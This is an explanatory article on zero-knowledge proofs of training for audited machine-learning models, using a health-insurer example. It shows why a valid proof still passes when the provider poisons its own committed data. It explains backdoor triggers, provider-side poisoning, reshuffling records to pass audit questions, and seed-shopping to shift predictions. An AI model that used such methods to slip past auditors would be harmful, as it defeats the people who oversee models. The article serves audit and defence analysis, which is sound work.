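# Data poisoning and zero-knowledge model audits: what a proof of training does and does not rule out

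## What does a zero-knowledge audit promise, and what is data poisoning?

A zero-knowledge audit lets an outside examiner check a machine-learning model without seeing it. The company that trained the model keeps its data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour) private, and gives the examiner cryptographic proofs of particular facts about them. One such proof, a *proof of training*, shows that the weights came from running a stated training procedure on a dataset the company fixed in advance. Data poisoning is tampering with training examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves. A proof of training covers the computation that leads from data to weights, and that computation starts from whatever data the company supplies, including poisoned data.

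In US health insurance, for example, the Affordable Care Act lets insurers set premiums on only five factors: location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependents (Policharla, 2024, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*). A regulator cannot confirm that a pricing model ignores other attributes just by checking that they are missing from the dataset. Household income, number of dependents, age and location are often good proxies for gender and race, so a model can pick up excluded attributes through permitted ones. The regulator therefore wants to know how the insurer trained the model and on what data. But the insurer may not share its patient records, and its competitors would like to have the model.

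*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) explains why the conventional solutions are poor. The insurer could release the data, the random seed and the final weights so that others can replay the training, but this would reveal everything it wanted to protect. It could admit a third party whom both sides trust, but that party needs access to the trade secrets, rare expertise and tight security. Policharla adds that auditors have typically been for-profit firms paid by the companies they audit. Or several parties could run the training jointly under multi-party computation, a family of protocols for computing on data that participants keep hidden from one another. For an eight-layer neural network, versions that withstand cheating participants might need 5 petabytes of traffic, or $450,000 in cloud fees.

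Zero-knowledge proofs are the alternative. The *provider* (cryptographers say "prover") trains the model and produces the proof. The *auditor* ("verifier") checks the proof and decides what it shows. Here the provider is the insurer, and the auditor is the regulator or someone acting for it.

### Commitment, zero knowledge, knowledge soundness

A *commitment* is a short string that fixes hidden data so that nobody can change them later without detection. The provider computes com = Commit(m; ρ) from the data m and a fresh random value ρ, and hands over com. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires the commitment to be *hiding*, meaning that com leaks nothing about m, and *binding*, meaning that no one can feasibly open the same com to two different values of m.

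A bidder can seal a bid by attaching a long random number to the price, running both through a hash function (which turns any input into a short fingerprint) and posting the result. Rivals cannot read the price, and the bidder cannot revise it after seeing their bids. Without the random number, a rival could hash every plausible price until one matched. An insurer's commitment to its model also lets customers later demand proof that their premium came from the model the auditor examined, and not from a replacement.

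A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the textbook illustration, a person who sees colour wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them again, and the person says whether they were swapped. Someone bluffing would be right half the time, so the chance of bluffing through twenty rounds is below one in a million. The friend still does not know which ball is red. The formal definition of "reveals nothing" requires a simulator, an algorithm that sees only the public statement and can still produce a transcript that looks just like a real one. The auditor could therefore learn as much from the simulator's transcript as from the real one.

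*Knowledge soundness* protects the auditor against a cheating provider by requiring that a prover who convinces the auditor hold hidden data that satisfy the statement, not merely that such data exist. For example, a quick test can show that 8,051 has factors because it is not prime, while a proof of knowledge shows that the prover knows the factors, 83 and 97. The difference matters for numbers hundreds of digits long, which can be easy to test but infeasible to factor. Formally, every efficient cheating prover has a matching *extractor*, an algorithm that uses access to the inside of the prover's program to recover the hidden data. The chance that the auditor accepts but the extractor fails to recover valid data is negligible. Auditors do not have this access, which is why the guarantee can coexist with zero knowledge. The guarantee holds against provers with bounded computing power, and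 only while the underlying hash function and proof system remain unbroken.

### The proof-of-training relation

Every zero-knowledge proof is about some relation between a public statement and hidden evidence, the "witness". An accepted proof tells the auditor that the provider holds a witness for that relation. Anything that nobody wrote into the relation lies outside the guarantee, so the relation is the first thing to read. For a proof of training it looks like this:

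- Public: a commitment com_S to the dataset, a commitment com_h to the weights, and the training procedure Train, with its architecture, objective and settings.
- Hidden: the dataset S, the training randomness r, the weights h, and the random values ρ_S and ρ_h inside the two commitments.
- Check: com_S = Commit(S; ρ_S), com_h = Commit(h; ρ_h), and h = Train(S, r).

The randomness r covers choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Luck and colleagues treat it as part of the dataset and write h = Train(S).

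Suppose Train just takes an average. An insurer with three past claims of $200, $400 and $900 gets a one-number model, $500. It publishes a commitment to the list and another to the number, then proves to an auditor that the number is the average of the list, without revealing either. If it had committed to the same list but to $450 instead of $500, it would have had only a negligible chance of producing a proof the auditor would accept.

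Real training procedures are far longer, but the form of the guarantee stays the same. *ZKBoost* (2026) proves training for XGBoost, a popular method that builds a model out of many decision trees. It states that anyone who outputs a valid proof must "know" a dataset and a valid model derived from it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between cryptography and AI, uses the term *computational integrity* for assurance that an output really came from running the stated program on the input. The survey treats proofs of training as a young field where formal definitions and prototypes are beginning to appear, because training runs long, involves randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex than running a finished model.

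The name "proof of training" is not a reliable guide to what is proved. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses it for a proof about large language models whose public inputs are the architecture, the objective, some evaluation sequences, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score. The hidden inputs are the weights and the model's intermediate activations, plus a reference checkpoint when the statement compares two states of the model. An accepted proof shows that the committed model attains the claimed score on those sequences. In this relation, S denotes the public evaluation text, and there is no hidden training dataset, so an auditor who needs to verify h = Train(S, r) needs a different proof.

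### Poisoning by outsiders and by the provider

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The attack may damage the model's performance in general. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, for example, researchers trained the filters on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filters began to flag legitimate messages. An attack may also change the model's answers on only a few chosen cases.

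A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack, pasted a small patch onto some of the training images in 2017 and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class. In an insurer's model, the trigger might be an odd combination of billing codes. The trigger needs to be rare in ordinary use, or people would set it off by accident and grow suspicious.

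The word "part" in the definition of poisoning is important for an audit. Research on poisoning developed around *outsider poisoning*, in which a third party plants material that the provider unknowingly takes in. For instance, a clinic might file doctored claims, expecting the insurer to train on them. The provider is the victim. It wants an accurate model and can inspect all the data it holds. In the usual formal setting, which Luck and colleagues describe, the planted examples never outnumber the clean ones.

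In *provider poisoning*, by contrast, the insurer itself is the adversary. It has a motive because it saves money on every claim the model denies, as long as the model still passes its audit. It can choose the whole dataset, so any share of the examples, even all of them, may be poisoned. The auditor must defend against this without seeing the data or the weights.

Defences against outsiders rely heavily on data the adversary does not control, and there is none when the provider is the adversary. Data sanitization, which cleans a dataset before training, is based on the observation that poisoned examples typically differ from those the adversary does not control. One early method drops an example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy, and later ones look for outliers or suspicious clusters. An auditor could instruct the insurer to run such a filter, but a malicious provider can ignore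 the instruction, as Luck and colleagues point out. A stricter auditor could write the filter into Train, so that an accepted proof shows the provider ran it. Even then, the filter would compare each example with the rest of a dataset that the same provider wrote, and if all the examples were skewed the same way, none would stand out.

Defences with a mathematical guarantee have the same problem. One design splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. Each planted example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 250 models vote 150 to 100 to approve a claim, an outsider needs at least 25 planted examples to force a tie. But a provider that supplies the data for all 250 parts controls every vote.

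Such defences can still be useful against a dishonest provider. Methods that search a finished model for a trigger, for example, work the same way whoever planted it, though an auditor who holds only a commitment to the weights cannot run them directly. Researchers who design certificates often say explicitly that their work does not address this problem. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes from its threat model attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges the committed dataset. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name data poisoning as one of two major limitations of ZKAudit, their system for proving both the training run and later answers to auditors' questions.

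### What an auditor may want to have proved

Few regulators care about h = Train(S, r) for its own sake. They want it as a step towards something they can act on, and the claims that come up in audits go well beyond it:

- These data made these weights. This is the proof-of-training relation itself.
- No other data did. The insurer might have shaped the model beforehand on records it had no right to use, and then put forward a tidy final run. The claim concerns the model's whole history.
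- A given work was not used. A photographer may want to know whether a provider trained on their pictures. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues test a version of this by comparing features extracted from every training item with features of the protected one.
- The data are representative. This compares S with something outside it, such as the population whose premiums the model will set.
- The model is fair, accurate or private. Each word needs a definition before anyone can prove anything. Accuracy usually means that the error rate on an *audit set*, the test examples on which the auditor measures the model, stays below a public threshold. A common fairness measure, demographic parity, is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, so a model that approves 62% of one group and 58% of the other has a gap of 0.04. Privacy often means differential privacy: adding or removing one person's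 record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which for ε = 0.1 is about 1.105, a rise of roughly a tenth. Of nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues examined, four certify accuracy, four some form of fairness and one differential privacy.
- The model has no backdoor. This claim ranges over every input that anyone might ever send, including those with a trigger known only to the person who planted it.

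## How is a proof of training made, and what cheating does it catch?

To prove that a committed dataset produced a committed model, a provider has to account for every step of the training run. In stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, each step begins by running the model on a small batch of examples (the *forward pass*). The provider then works backwards from the errors to find how a small change in each weight would affect them (the *backward pass*), and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error (the *update*). A large run repeats these steps millions of times.

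### ZKAudit step by step

ZKAudit, the 2024 system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, turns such a run into a chain of proofs:

1. The provider commits to each training example separately and publishes the commitments in alphabetical order.
2. It uses *verified randomness*, random bits that it can neither choose nor predict and that anyone can check, to set the order in which training will visit the examples.
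3. Starting from random weights or from a public pre-trained model, it trains in that order and proves each batch. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Where the provider keeps some layers frozen, only their forward pass needs proving.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. From then on, an auditor can send an *audit function*, a computation to run on the committed data and weights. The provider returns the output with a proof that it computed the function correctly. Inside that proof it hashes the weights again, which ties the answer to the model from step 4.

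Suppose an insurer's model has a single weight w and predicts a patient's yearly cost, in thousands of dollars, as w times the number of chronic conditions. The weight is 3, and the next patient has two conditions and cost 10. The forward pass gives 3·2 = 6, which is 4 too low. If training minimises half the squared error, the backward pass gives a slope of (6 − 10)·2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1 (the factor that keeps each move small), the update gives 3 − 0.1·(−8) = 3.8. The proof for this step shows that the committed example, the old weight and the new weight satisfy these equations, without revealing any of the four numbers. The next step must start from the same hidden 3.8.

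### Turning training into whole-number equations

Proof systems of this kind can only add and multiply whole numbers modulo a large prime p, which means that counting returns to 0 after p − 1. The provider has to translate training into that arithmetic. In ZKAudit, the provider writes every intermediate number into a large grid that must obey three kinds of rule. The first requires two cells to be equal. The second requires a row to satisfy a polynomial equation, such as z − (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) = 0 for a sum of products. The third requires the values in a group of cells to appear together in a fixed table of allowed values. Tables handle functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and can't be expressed as a simple polynomial.

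The proof system encodes the grid as polynomials, commits to them and tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false claim passes the test with probability at most d/p, which is negligible when the prime p is hundreds of bits long. Testing at a point is also much less work than repeating the computation. In ZKAudit's image experiments, each proof was about 9 kilobytes long and took 10 milliseconds to check.

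Weights and gradients are mostly fractions, which the provider stores in *fixed-point* form by multiplying each one by a scale factor and rounding. With a scale factor of 1,000, the weight 3.8 becomes 3,800. The product of two such numbers includes the scale factor twice, so the provider has to divide it by 1,000. Arithmetic modulo a prime has no division with rounding, so the provider supplies the quotient and remainder, and the proof checks them by multiplication.

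To round a/c down, the rule is a = b·c + r, with r at least 0 and less than c. For 7/4 this gives 7 = 1·4 + 3, so the answer is 1, although 1.75 is closer to 2. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use a different rule that rounds to the nearest whole number:

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 7/4, the left side is 2·7 + 4 = 18, and 18 = 2·4·2 + 2, so b = 2 and r = 2. The choice between rounding to the nearest integer and rounding down matters because the learning rate makes updates small, and rounding can remove much of a small number. When the team switched three image classifiers from rounding to the nearest integer to rounding down, the classifiers' accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark fell by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

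Softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, needs similar care. If two classes have true probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, their numerators, in thousandths, might be 500 and 1,000, with a sum of 1,500. Dividing each by the sum and rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1, which loses the actual probabilities. ZKAudit multiplies the numerators by 1,000 again before dividing, and gets 333 and 667 thousandths.

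Counting modulo a prime also gives a dishonest provider a way to cheat. Suppose the prime p were 31 and the provider claimed that 7 divided by 4 is 9, remainder 2. Since 9·4 + 2 = 38, and 38 equals 7 modulo 31, the division equation holds and the remainder is small enough. *ZKBoost*, the proof of training for decision-tree models, prevents this with a *range check* that requires the quotient to be no larger than p/c, where c is the divisor. The limit here is 7 after rounding down, so 9 fails. ZKBoost adds such checks for every intermediate value that the provider commits to. Without them, a provider could flip the result of a "greater than" comparison and pass off a tree whose branching rules are not the best ones for the data. The ZKBoost team found gaps in earlier proofs of training and of model outputs that let a provider deviate from the correct computation, so an auditor should have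 someone review the equations too.

### How the chances of forgery add up

Cryptographers measure the strength of a hash function or proof system in bits. At λ bits, the chance of a successful forgery is roughly 2^−λ. A training run needs many hashes and proofs, and a single forged one could break the chain. For D examples and T steps, ZKAudit produces at most D + 4T hashes, commitments and proofs. In the worst case their chances of failure simply add up:

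(D + 4T) · 2^−λ = 2^−(λ − log₂(D + 4T)).

The loss is therefore log₂(D + 4T) bits. For a million training steps on one of the ZKAudit datasets, which has 15,557 images, D + 4T is 4,015,557, and its logarithm is just under 22. A system with 128 bits of security keeps 106, or about one chance in 10³². The main text of the ZKAudit paper writes the requirement as a product, (D + 4T)λ, and its appendix writes the remaining security as λ divided by D + 4T. Neither can be right, since dividing 128 by four million would leave almost no security. The team's estimate of a loss of about 25 bits over millions of steps fits the logarithm.

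ZKAudit's shorter proofs also depend on a one-time setup that creates public parameters from a secret number. Anyone who knew the number could forge proofs. The setup that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used had more than 75 participants, and it is secure if even one of them was honest. A variant with longer proofs needs no such setup.

### What proving costs

In 2023 Policharla, Sanjam Garg and five colleagues gave the first formal definition of a zero-knowledge proof of training and built one for logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions. Their test dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about one second, and proving took about 4,200 times as long. Of that time, 3,690 seconds went to checks on the data, which the provider could reuse for another model trained on the same data, and 518 seconds went to the part that depended on the model. The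 auditor needed less than half a minute to check the proof, but had to receive up to 350 megabytes. An earlier attempt by others, using a general-purpose proof system, had run out of memory on a linear model with 2,000 data points.

ZKAudit applied the method to image classifiers in 2024. Proving one gradient step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds for MobileNet v2, a network small enough for phones, depending on the scale factor. At the slowest rate, one pass over a set of 1,020 flower photographs would take 93 hours and cost about $120 at the cloud price the team paid, and training usually needs many passes. The team estimated that a proved image-training run would cost as little as $282 for a model within one percentage point of ordinary accuracy, and that comparing two proved runs of a film recommender would cost $8,456. They carried out the training in full but calculated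 the total cost of the proofs from measured proving times. Fixed-point training reduced accuracy only slightly, from 39.0% to 38.5% on skin diseases, from 80.4% to 79.7% on flowers and from 50.4% to 49.8% on cars.

Other systems reduce the work by using the structure of the model. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) handles ReLU by splitting each number into its absolute value and a sign bit, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. ReLU is then the product of the two, so −3 becomes 3·0 = 0 and 5 becomes 5·1 = 5. Because the provider has committed to all these values, it does not have to prove the layers and steps in the order it computed them. It can stack many similar operations and prove them together on a graphics processor (GPU). Kaizen, a 2024 system for deep networks, merges the proofs of successive steps into one short proof.

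For language models, researchers have started with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. VeriLoRA, first presented as *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers a fine-tuning method called LoRA, which freezes the billions of original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey with new measurements, also lists VeriDP, which proves that each step of a privacy-preserving training run limited each example's influence and added the promised noise.

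| System | Model | Unit of work | Proving time | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | One step on one image | 48–328 seconds | Waiwitlikhit and colleagues |
| zkDL | 8 layers, 10 million parameters | One update on 64 images | Under 1 second | Sun and colleagues |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | One training iteration | About 15 minutes | *zkLLMPoT* |
| ZKBoost | 100 decision trees | The whole run | 19–53 minutes | *ZKBoost* |
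| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters | One fine-tuning step on one text | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for commitments | Liao and colleagues |
| VeriDP | Up to 11.2 million parameters | One example in one step | 0.34–8.5 seconds | Xia and colleagues |

The rows differ in hardware, security level and number format, so they give orders of magnitude, not a ranking. The systems also prove different statements. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that zkDL and Kaizen leave out softmax and train classifiers on squared error instead, which is easier to prove but not how people normally train a classifier.

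In the VeriLoRA tests, commitments and proof together took 803 seconds for the slowest model, which had 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a thousand steps on one text each would take a GPU more than nine days. Verification took less than four seconds in those tests. Xia and colleagues later ran the system on texts of 64 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that verification took 14% to 31% of the proving time, so an auditor of a long run would also need substantial computing power. A newer fine-tuning system, VFT, takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds a step on two to four GPUs and can combine the step proofs into a single certificate for the run, but its published results do not include the model's size.

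Xia and colleagues attribute the heavy computation to a mismatch between AI hardware and proof systems. GPUs are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas the numbers in many proofs are about 256 bits long. The provider also has to account for every intermediate value, not just the weights. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters, those values take up about 2.9 terabytes. They fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

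### Checking the result instead of the run

A proof can establish the result of a computation without repeating it. XGBoost training grows each tree from the root down, choosing at each branch the question that best separates the records, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Repeating this inside a proof would take a lot of computation, because the provider would have to sort hidden records at hidden branches. ZKBoost instead starts from the finished trees. It sends every record down each tree to see which leaf it reaches, rebuilds the tallies for each branch from the leaves up, and checks that every branch uses the best available question and every leaf has the right value. The ZKBoost paper proves that a set of trees passes these checks if and only if the training procedure would have produced it. Since the trees are already known, the provider can also check them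 in parallel.

The times in the table are for trees of depth 5 on datasets of up to about 40,000 records, with the provider and auditor on a fast local network. Over a slower connection, the times rose to 32 to 93 minutes. The two sides also exchanged 52 to 154 gigabytes, because this version needs both of them online. This version convinces the auditor who takes part but leaves no proof that others can check later.

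In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), Tan, Gascón and colleagues prove that the committed weights are close to the best possible weights for the committed data. The statement they prove no longer includes the training procedure. This works for *convex* problems, where the error is shaped like a single bowl, so training cannot get stuck at a low point that is not the lowest.

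For the insurer with claims of $200, $400 and $900, the best one-number model is the average, $500. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences between the model w and the claims, its slope is 3w − 1,500. The slope is 0 at the best model and changes by 3 for every dollar that w moves away from it. If the committed model is $501, the slope is 3, which shows that the model is 3/3 = $1 from the best one without anyone having to compute the best one.

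The general rule has the same form:

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / m.

Here w* is the best set of weights, ∇L(w) is the slope of the error L at the committed weights, and m is a lower bound on how sharply the bowl curves. It is often hard to find m, but many models discourage large weights by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ is now the strength of the penalty. This makes m at least λ. If the slope has length 0.001 and λ is 0.25, the committed weights lie within 0.004 of the best ones. To allow for rounding, the proof carries an upper and a lower limit for every number, so rounding errors can make the proved distance larger than the true one, but never smaller.

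The size of this statement does not depend on the number of training steps. Tan and colleagues tested their approach on five datasets with logistic regression and support vector machines, two simple kinds of classifier. Their proof needed up to 246 times fewer logical operations than a proof of the whole training run. When the proof system worked with additions and multiplications instead of single bits, the saving was at most fivefold.

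Tan and colleagues' main motive was security. A provider that chooses its own random seed can train many models honestly and keep the one it likes best. With 1,000 seeds, the researchers could flip up to 13.4% of a model's confident predictions. Requiring a proof that the model is close to a single best solution leaves much less room for this. But a proof about the result cannot support a claim about the process, such as that the provider added privacy noise at every step. It also does not carry over to deep networks as people usually train them, because their error function is not convex. Tan and colleagues list some networks for which others have found convex versions, but did not test their method on any of them.

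### A design for frontier training

None of these systems comes near the scale of a frontier training run, in which thousands of GPUs train a model with hundreds of billions of weights from scratch. An earlier policy analysis estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of such a run by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed avoiding most of that cost by proving only small samples of the run (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*).

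Existing proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, but GPUs train with floating-point numbers, which round differently depending on the order of the additions. A fixed-point proof therefore covers a different calculation from the GPU's. A provider can avoid this mismatch by doing the real training in fixed point, as in ZKAudit, but frontier developers are unlikely to accept that. The new design would instead prove the GPU's own floating-point operations.

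Before training, the provider would commit to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the architecture, which would stay secret. During training, it would publish hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device controlled by the auditor would record hashes of the traffic between the machines, so the provider could not invent consistent records for a run that never took place. The auditor would then pick steps and individual numbers at random, and the provider would recompute them and prove that they match the published hashes.

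For each large matrix multiplication in a sampled step, the auditor would check 4,605 entries of the result. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. If only one entry in 100,000 were wrong, the same sample would miss all the wrong entries about 95% of the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured parts of the training overhead. Recomputing a step exactly requires the GPUs to round the same way every time, and enforcing this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. A test version of the hashing added 1.6% to 3.3%. They project an overhead of about 2% to 10% from these results, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run.

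The proofs are still theoretical. The researchers estimate that proving one full step of a 405-billion-parameter model would require 26 trillion elementary constraints. At the speed they assume, this would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours, or 0.07% of the ten million GPU-hours in the whole run. It would therefore be practical to prove only a small number of steps. If the auditor had 20 steps out of a million proved in full, a provider that had tampered with half of all the steps would almost certainly be caught, but one that had tampered with 1% would escape 82% of the time.

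The proposal lists 13 open problems and estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. ZKAudit and zkDL do this in fixed-point arithmetic, but nobody had yet done it in native floating point for even a million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models. According to the proposal, a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign of the protocol. The protocol does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

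### Replay, disputes and trusted chips

An auditor who can accept a weaker guarantee can use methods that need less computation, such as proof-of-learning. The provider saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training, and the auditor reruns a few of the stretches between them. This needs no special mathematics, but the auditor has to see the data and weights for those stretches, and gets only statistical evidence about the rest. Unless both sides force their hardware to round identically, the auditor also has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a provider may be able to hide small changes among them.

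*Optimistic* schemes accept a result unless somebody disputes it. In one version, several parties run the same training, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they differ and recomputes only that step. This works if at least one party is honest. *OVIG* (2026) takes an optimistic approach based on gradients, the slopes that determine each update. All such schemes save work on the runs that nobody disputes, so an auditor has to know who is watching and what they would gain from raising a challenge.

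Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a chip that can sign a statement about the program they ran. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses one on the main processor to monitor privacy-preserving training on ordinary GPUs, with modest overhead. Xia and colleagues describe a system in which the provider commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later reruns randomly chosen parts of the model in trusted hardware. It slowed training by 11% to 36%, and for a 14-billion-parameter model it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 examples. Both systems require the auditor to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the protected area. Relying on that trust may be acceptable for a health insurer and its regulator, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it a serious weakness for an agreement between states, because only a handful of companies make such chips.

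### The cheating that a valid proof excludes

With a full proof of training, the auditor does not have to trust the provider's hardware or staff. Suppose the insurer trains its pricing model as agreed and then edits the weights to charge one town more. The edited weights are no longer the output of the last training step, so the insurer cannot produce a valid proof for a commitment to them. It could still commit to the original weights and set premiums with the edited ones, unless customers also demand proof that each premium was computed with the committed weights.

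The insurer cannot skip or alter steps either. The two sides agree beforehand on the architecture, the learning rate and the number of steps. If the insurer promised a million steps and stopped after 900,000, it has no proofs for the rest. If it raised the learning rate for a favoured batch, the weights before and after that step do not satisfy the update equation. This protection depends on sound equations, including the range checks, and on proofs for every step. If the auditor checks only a sample of steps, it will probably miss a change confined to a few of them. A proof like that of Tan and colleagues checks that the weights are close to the best ones, however the insurer found them, so the number of steps does not matter.

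The insurer also cannot swap data after committing to it. If it learns that the regulator will look for signs of discrimination and replaces 500 unfavourable patient records, the new records will not match the published commitments. In ZKAudit, it also cannot leave records out or train on some more often than others, because the training order covers the whole committed list. But all these checks compare the training run only with the committed records. If the insurer had replaced the same 500 records before committing, the commitments would match and the proof would be valid.

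## Why does a valid proof pass when the data are poisoned?

An insurer that falsifies its records before committing to them can still produce a valid proof, because the proof-of-training relation puts almost no condition on the data. Apart from the two commitments, the only check is that h = Train(S, r). This holds for any dataset S in the right format, true or invented, as long as h is the result of running the training procedure on S.

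Besides knowledge soundness and zero knowledge, a proof system needs *completeness*, which means that a prover who holds a valid witness and follows the protocol always convinces the verifier. *ZKBoost* defines completeness for a prover with a dataset D and the model that training on D produces, with no exception for bad data. A proof system that rejected a correctly trained model because one patient record was false would therefore not be complete.

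Knowledge soundness doesn't help here either. If an extractor recovered the hidden dataset, it would recover the false records along with the true ones.

### One bad record in a regression

Take again the model that predicts a patient's yearly cost y, in thousands of dollars, as w times the number of chronic conditions x. This time the insurer picks the w that minimises the sum of the squared errors (y − wx)². At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

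w·Σx² = Σxy.

If the model y = wx is fitted by least squares, a proof can check the single equation w × (sum of x²) = (sum of xy). For the records (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), both sums are 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, so 14w = 14 and w = 1.

Now the insurer adds one bad record, (3,−5). The sum of x² rises by 9 to 23, and the sum of xy falls by 15 to −1. The check becomes 23w = −1, so w is about −0.043. For a patient with three conditions, the first model predicts a cost of $3,000 and the second predicts about −$130. Both proofs verify. A proof would fail only if the insurer paired one dataset with the other dataset's model, for example by committing to the four records and to w = 1, which fails the check because 23·1 is not −1.

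An auditor might object that no patient costs −$5,000 and ask for a check that y is never negative. Proofs of training can include such format checks. ZKBoost, which handles yes-or-no predictions, checks that every label is 0 or 1. This stops a provider from entering a label of 7, but not from entering 0 when the correct label is 1. In the regression, the insurer could pass the new check by adding (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), which falsely record three sick patients as costing nothing. The equation then becomes 28w = 14, and the predicted costs fall by half.

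To exclude false records, the relation would need a condition that separates them from true ones. Whether a patient cost $3,000 depends on what happened at a clinic, but S contains only what somebody wrote down. Researchers have added other kinds of conditions. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, checks every training record against a list that a bank has authorised and committed to separately. Sun and Zhang go further and claim that a proof can show a dataset to be free from poisoning, but that claim depends on what their proof checks about the data beyond the training equation.

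Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit "does not protect against data poisoning attacks". In an appendix on auditing Twitter's recommendations, they add that the auditor must separately be convinced that the input data are valid, and suggest proofs that the data came from a correctly executed database query. Such a proof would rule out tampering between the database and the training run, but both it and the training proof would still pass if the database contained a false entry.

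*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* assumes that the committed dataset is authentic, and says this is consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. An auditor who relies on one of these systems has to find out who authenticated the data.

### Why studying the proof harder does not help

Because the proof is zero-knowledge, even a clever auditor cannot detect poisoning from a trace in the proof, such as an unusual pattern in its numbers.

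Compare two insurers with four records each. Both have (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The clean insurer's fourth record is (3,3), which gives 23w = 23 and w = 1. The poisoner's is (3,−5), which gives w = −1/23. From either of them, the auditor receives a commitment to the data, a commitment to the weight and a proof. It is possible to turn what the clean insurer sends into what the poisoner sends, in three steps that no efficient test can notice:

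1. Replace the clean insurer's proof with a fake made by the simulator, the algorithm that sees only the public statement. Zero knowledge means that no efficient test can tell the fake from the real proof.
2. Replace the commitments to the clean records and to w = 1 with commitments to the poisoned records and to w = −1/23, and let the simulator make its fake from these instead. The commitments are hiding, so no efficient test can tell which data are inside, and the simulator never needed to know.
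3. Replace the fake with the poisoner's real proof. Zero knowledge applies again.

Suppose a test can tell a real proof from a simulated one with an advantage of at most ε₁, and can tell the commitments apart with an advantage of at most ε₂. The probability that the test reports "poisoned" can then differ between the two insurers by at most 2ε₁ + ε₂. If both numbers are 2^−100, an auditor guessing which insurer sent the proof beats a coin flip by less than one part in 10²⁹. If a provider commits to each of a million records separately, ε₂ grows about a millionfold but is still negligible.

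The same argument works for any two datasets of equal size that give the same public outputs. It assumes that the provider runs the proof software as written, but a provider with poisoned data has every reason to do so. It also means that a method for spotting poison in proofs would extract information about hidden records, which would break the privacy guarantee that protects honest insurers' patients. Cryptographers would treat that leak as a flaw in the proof system and repair it.

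An auditor can learn some facts about the training run from the public statement. With ZKAudit, the auditor can count the training examples from the published commitments and get the number of steps from the agreed procedure. ZKBoost makes the learning rate and the number of records, features and trees public. If a regulator knows that an insurer had 40,000 customers but counts 41,000 commitments, it can ask where the extra 1,000 came from. The insurer can avoid this question by replacing records instead of adding them, which leaves the count unchanged.

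A carelessly designed proof can reveal more than intended. XGBoost, for instance, prunes branches that do not improve a tree, and a proof that shows which branches it pruned reveals the tree's shape. ZKBoost prevents this by filling the empty places with dummy values. Because the shape depends on the data, such a leak could conceivably indicate that the data were poisoned, but auditors should not rely on a flaw in the proof to detect poisoning.

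Any audit output that the provider reveals also carries information. If the auditor asks for the average cost, the clean insurer's answer is $2,250 and the poisoner's is $250. But a poisoner who expects this question could take the clean insurer's four records and shuffle the costs among the patients, giving (1,3), (2,3), (3,2) and (3,1). The average is still $2,250, and every other statistic about the costs alone or the conditions alone is also unchanged, but Σxy drops from 23 to 18 and w from 1 to about 0.78. To catch this, the auditor would have to ask about costs and conditions together, and a poisoner could prepare for that question too.

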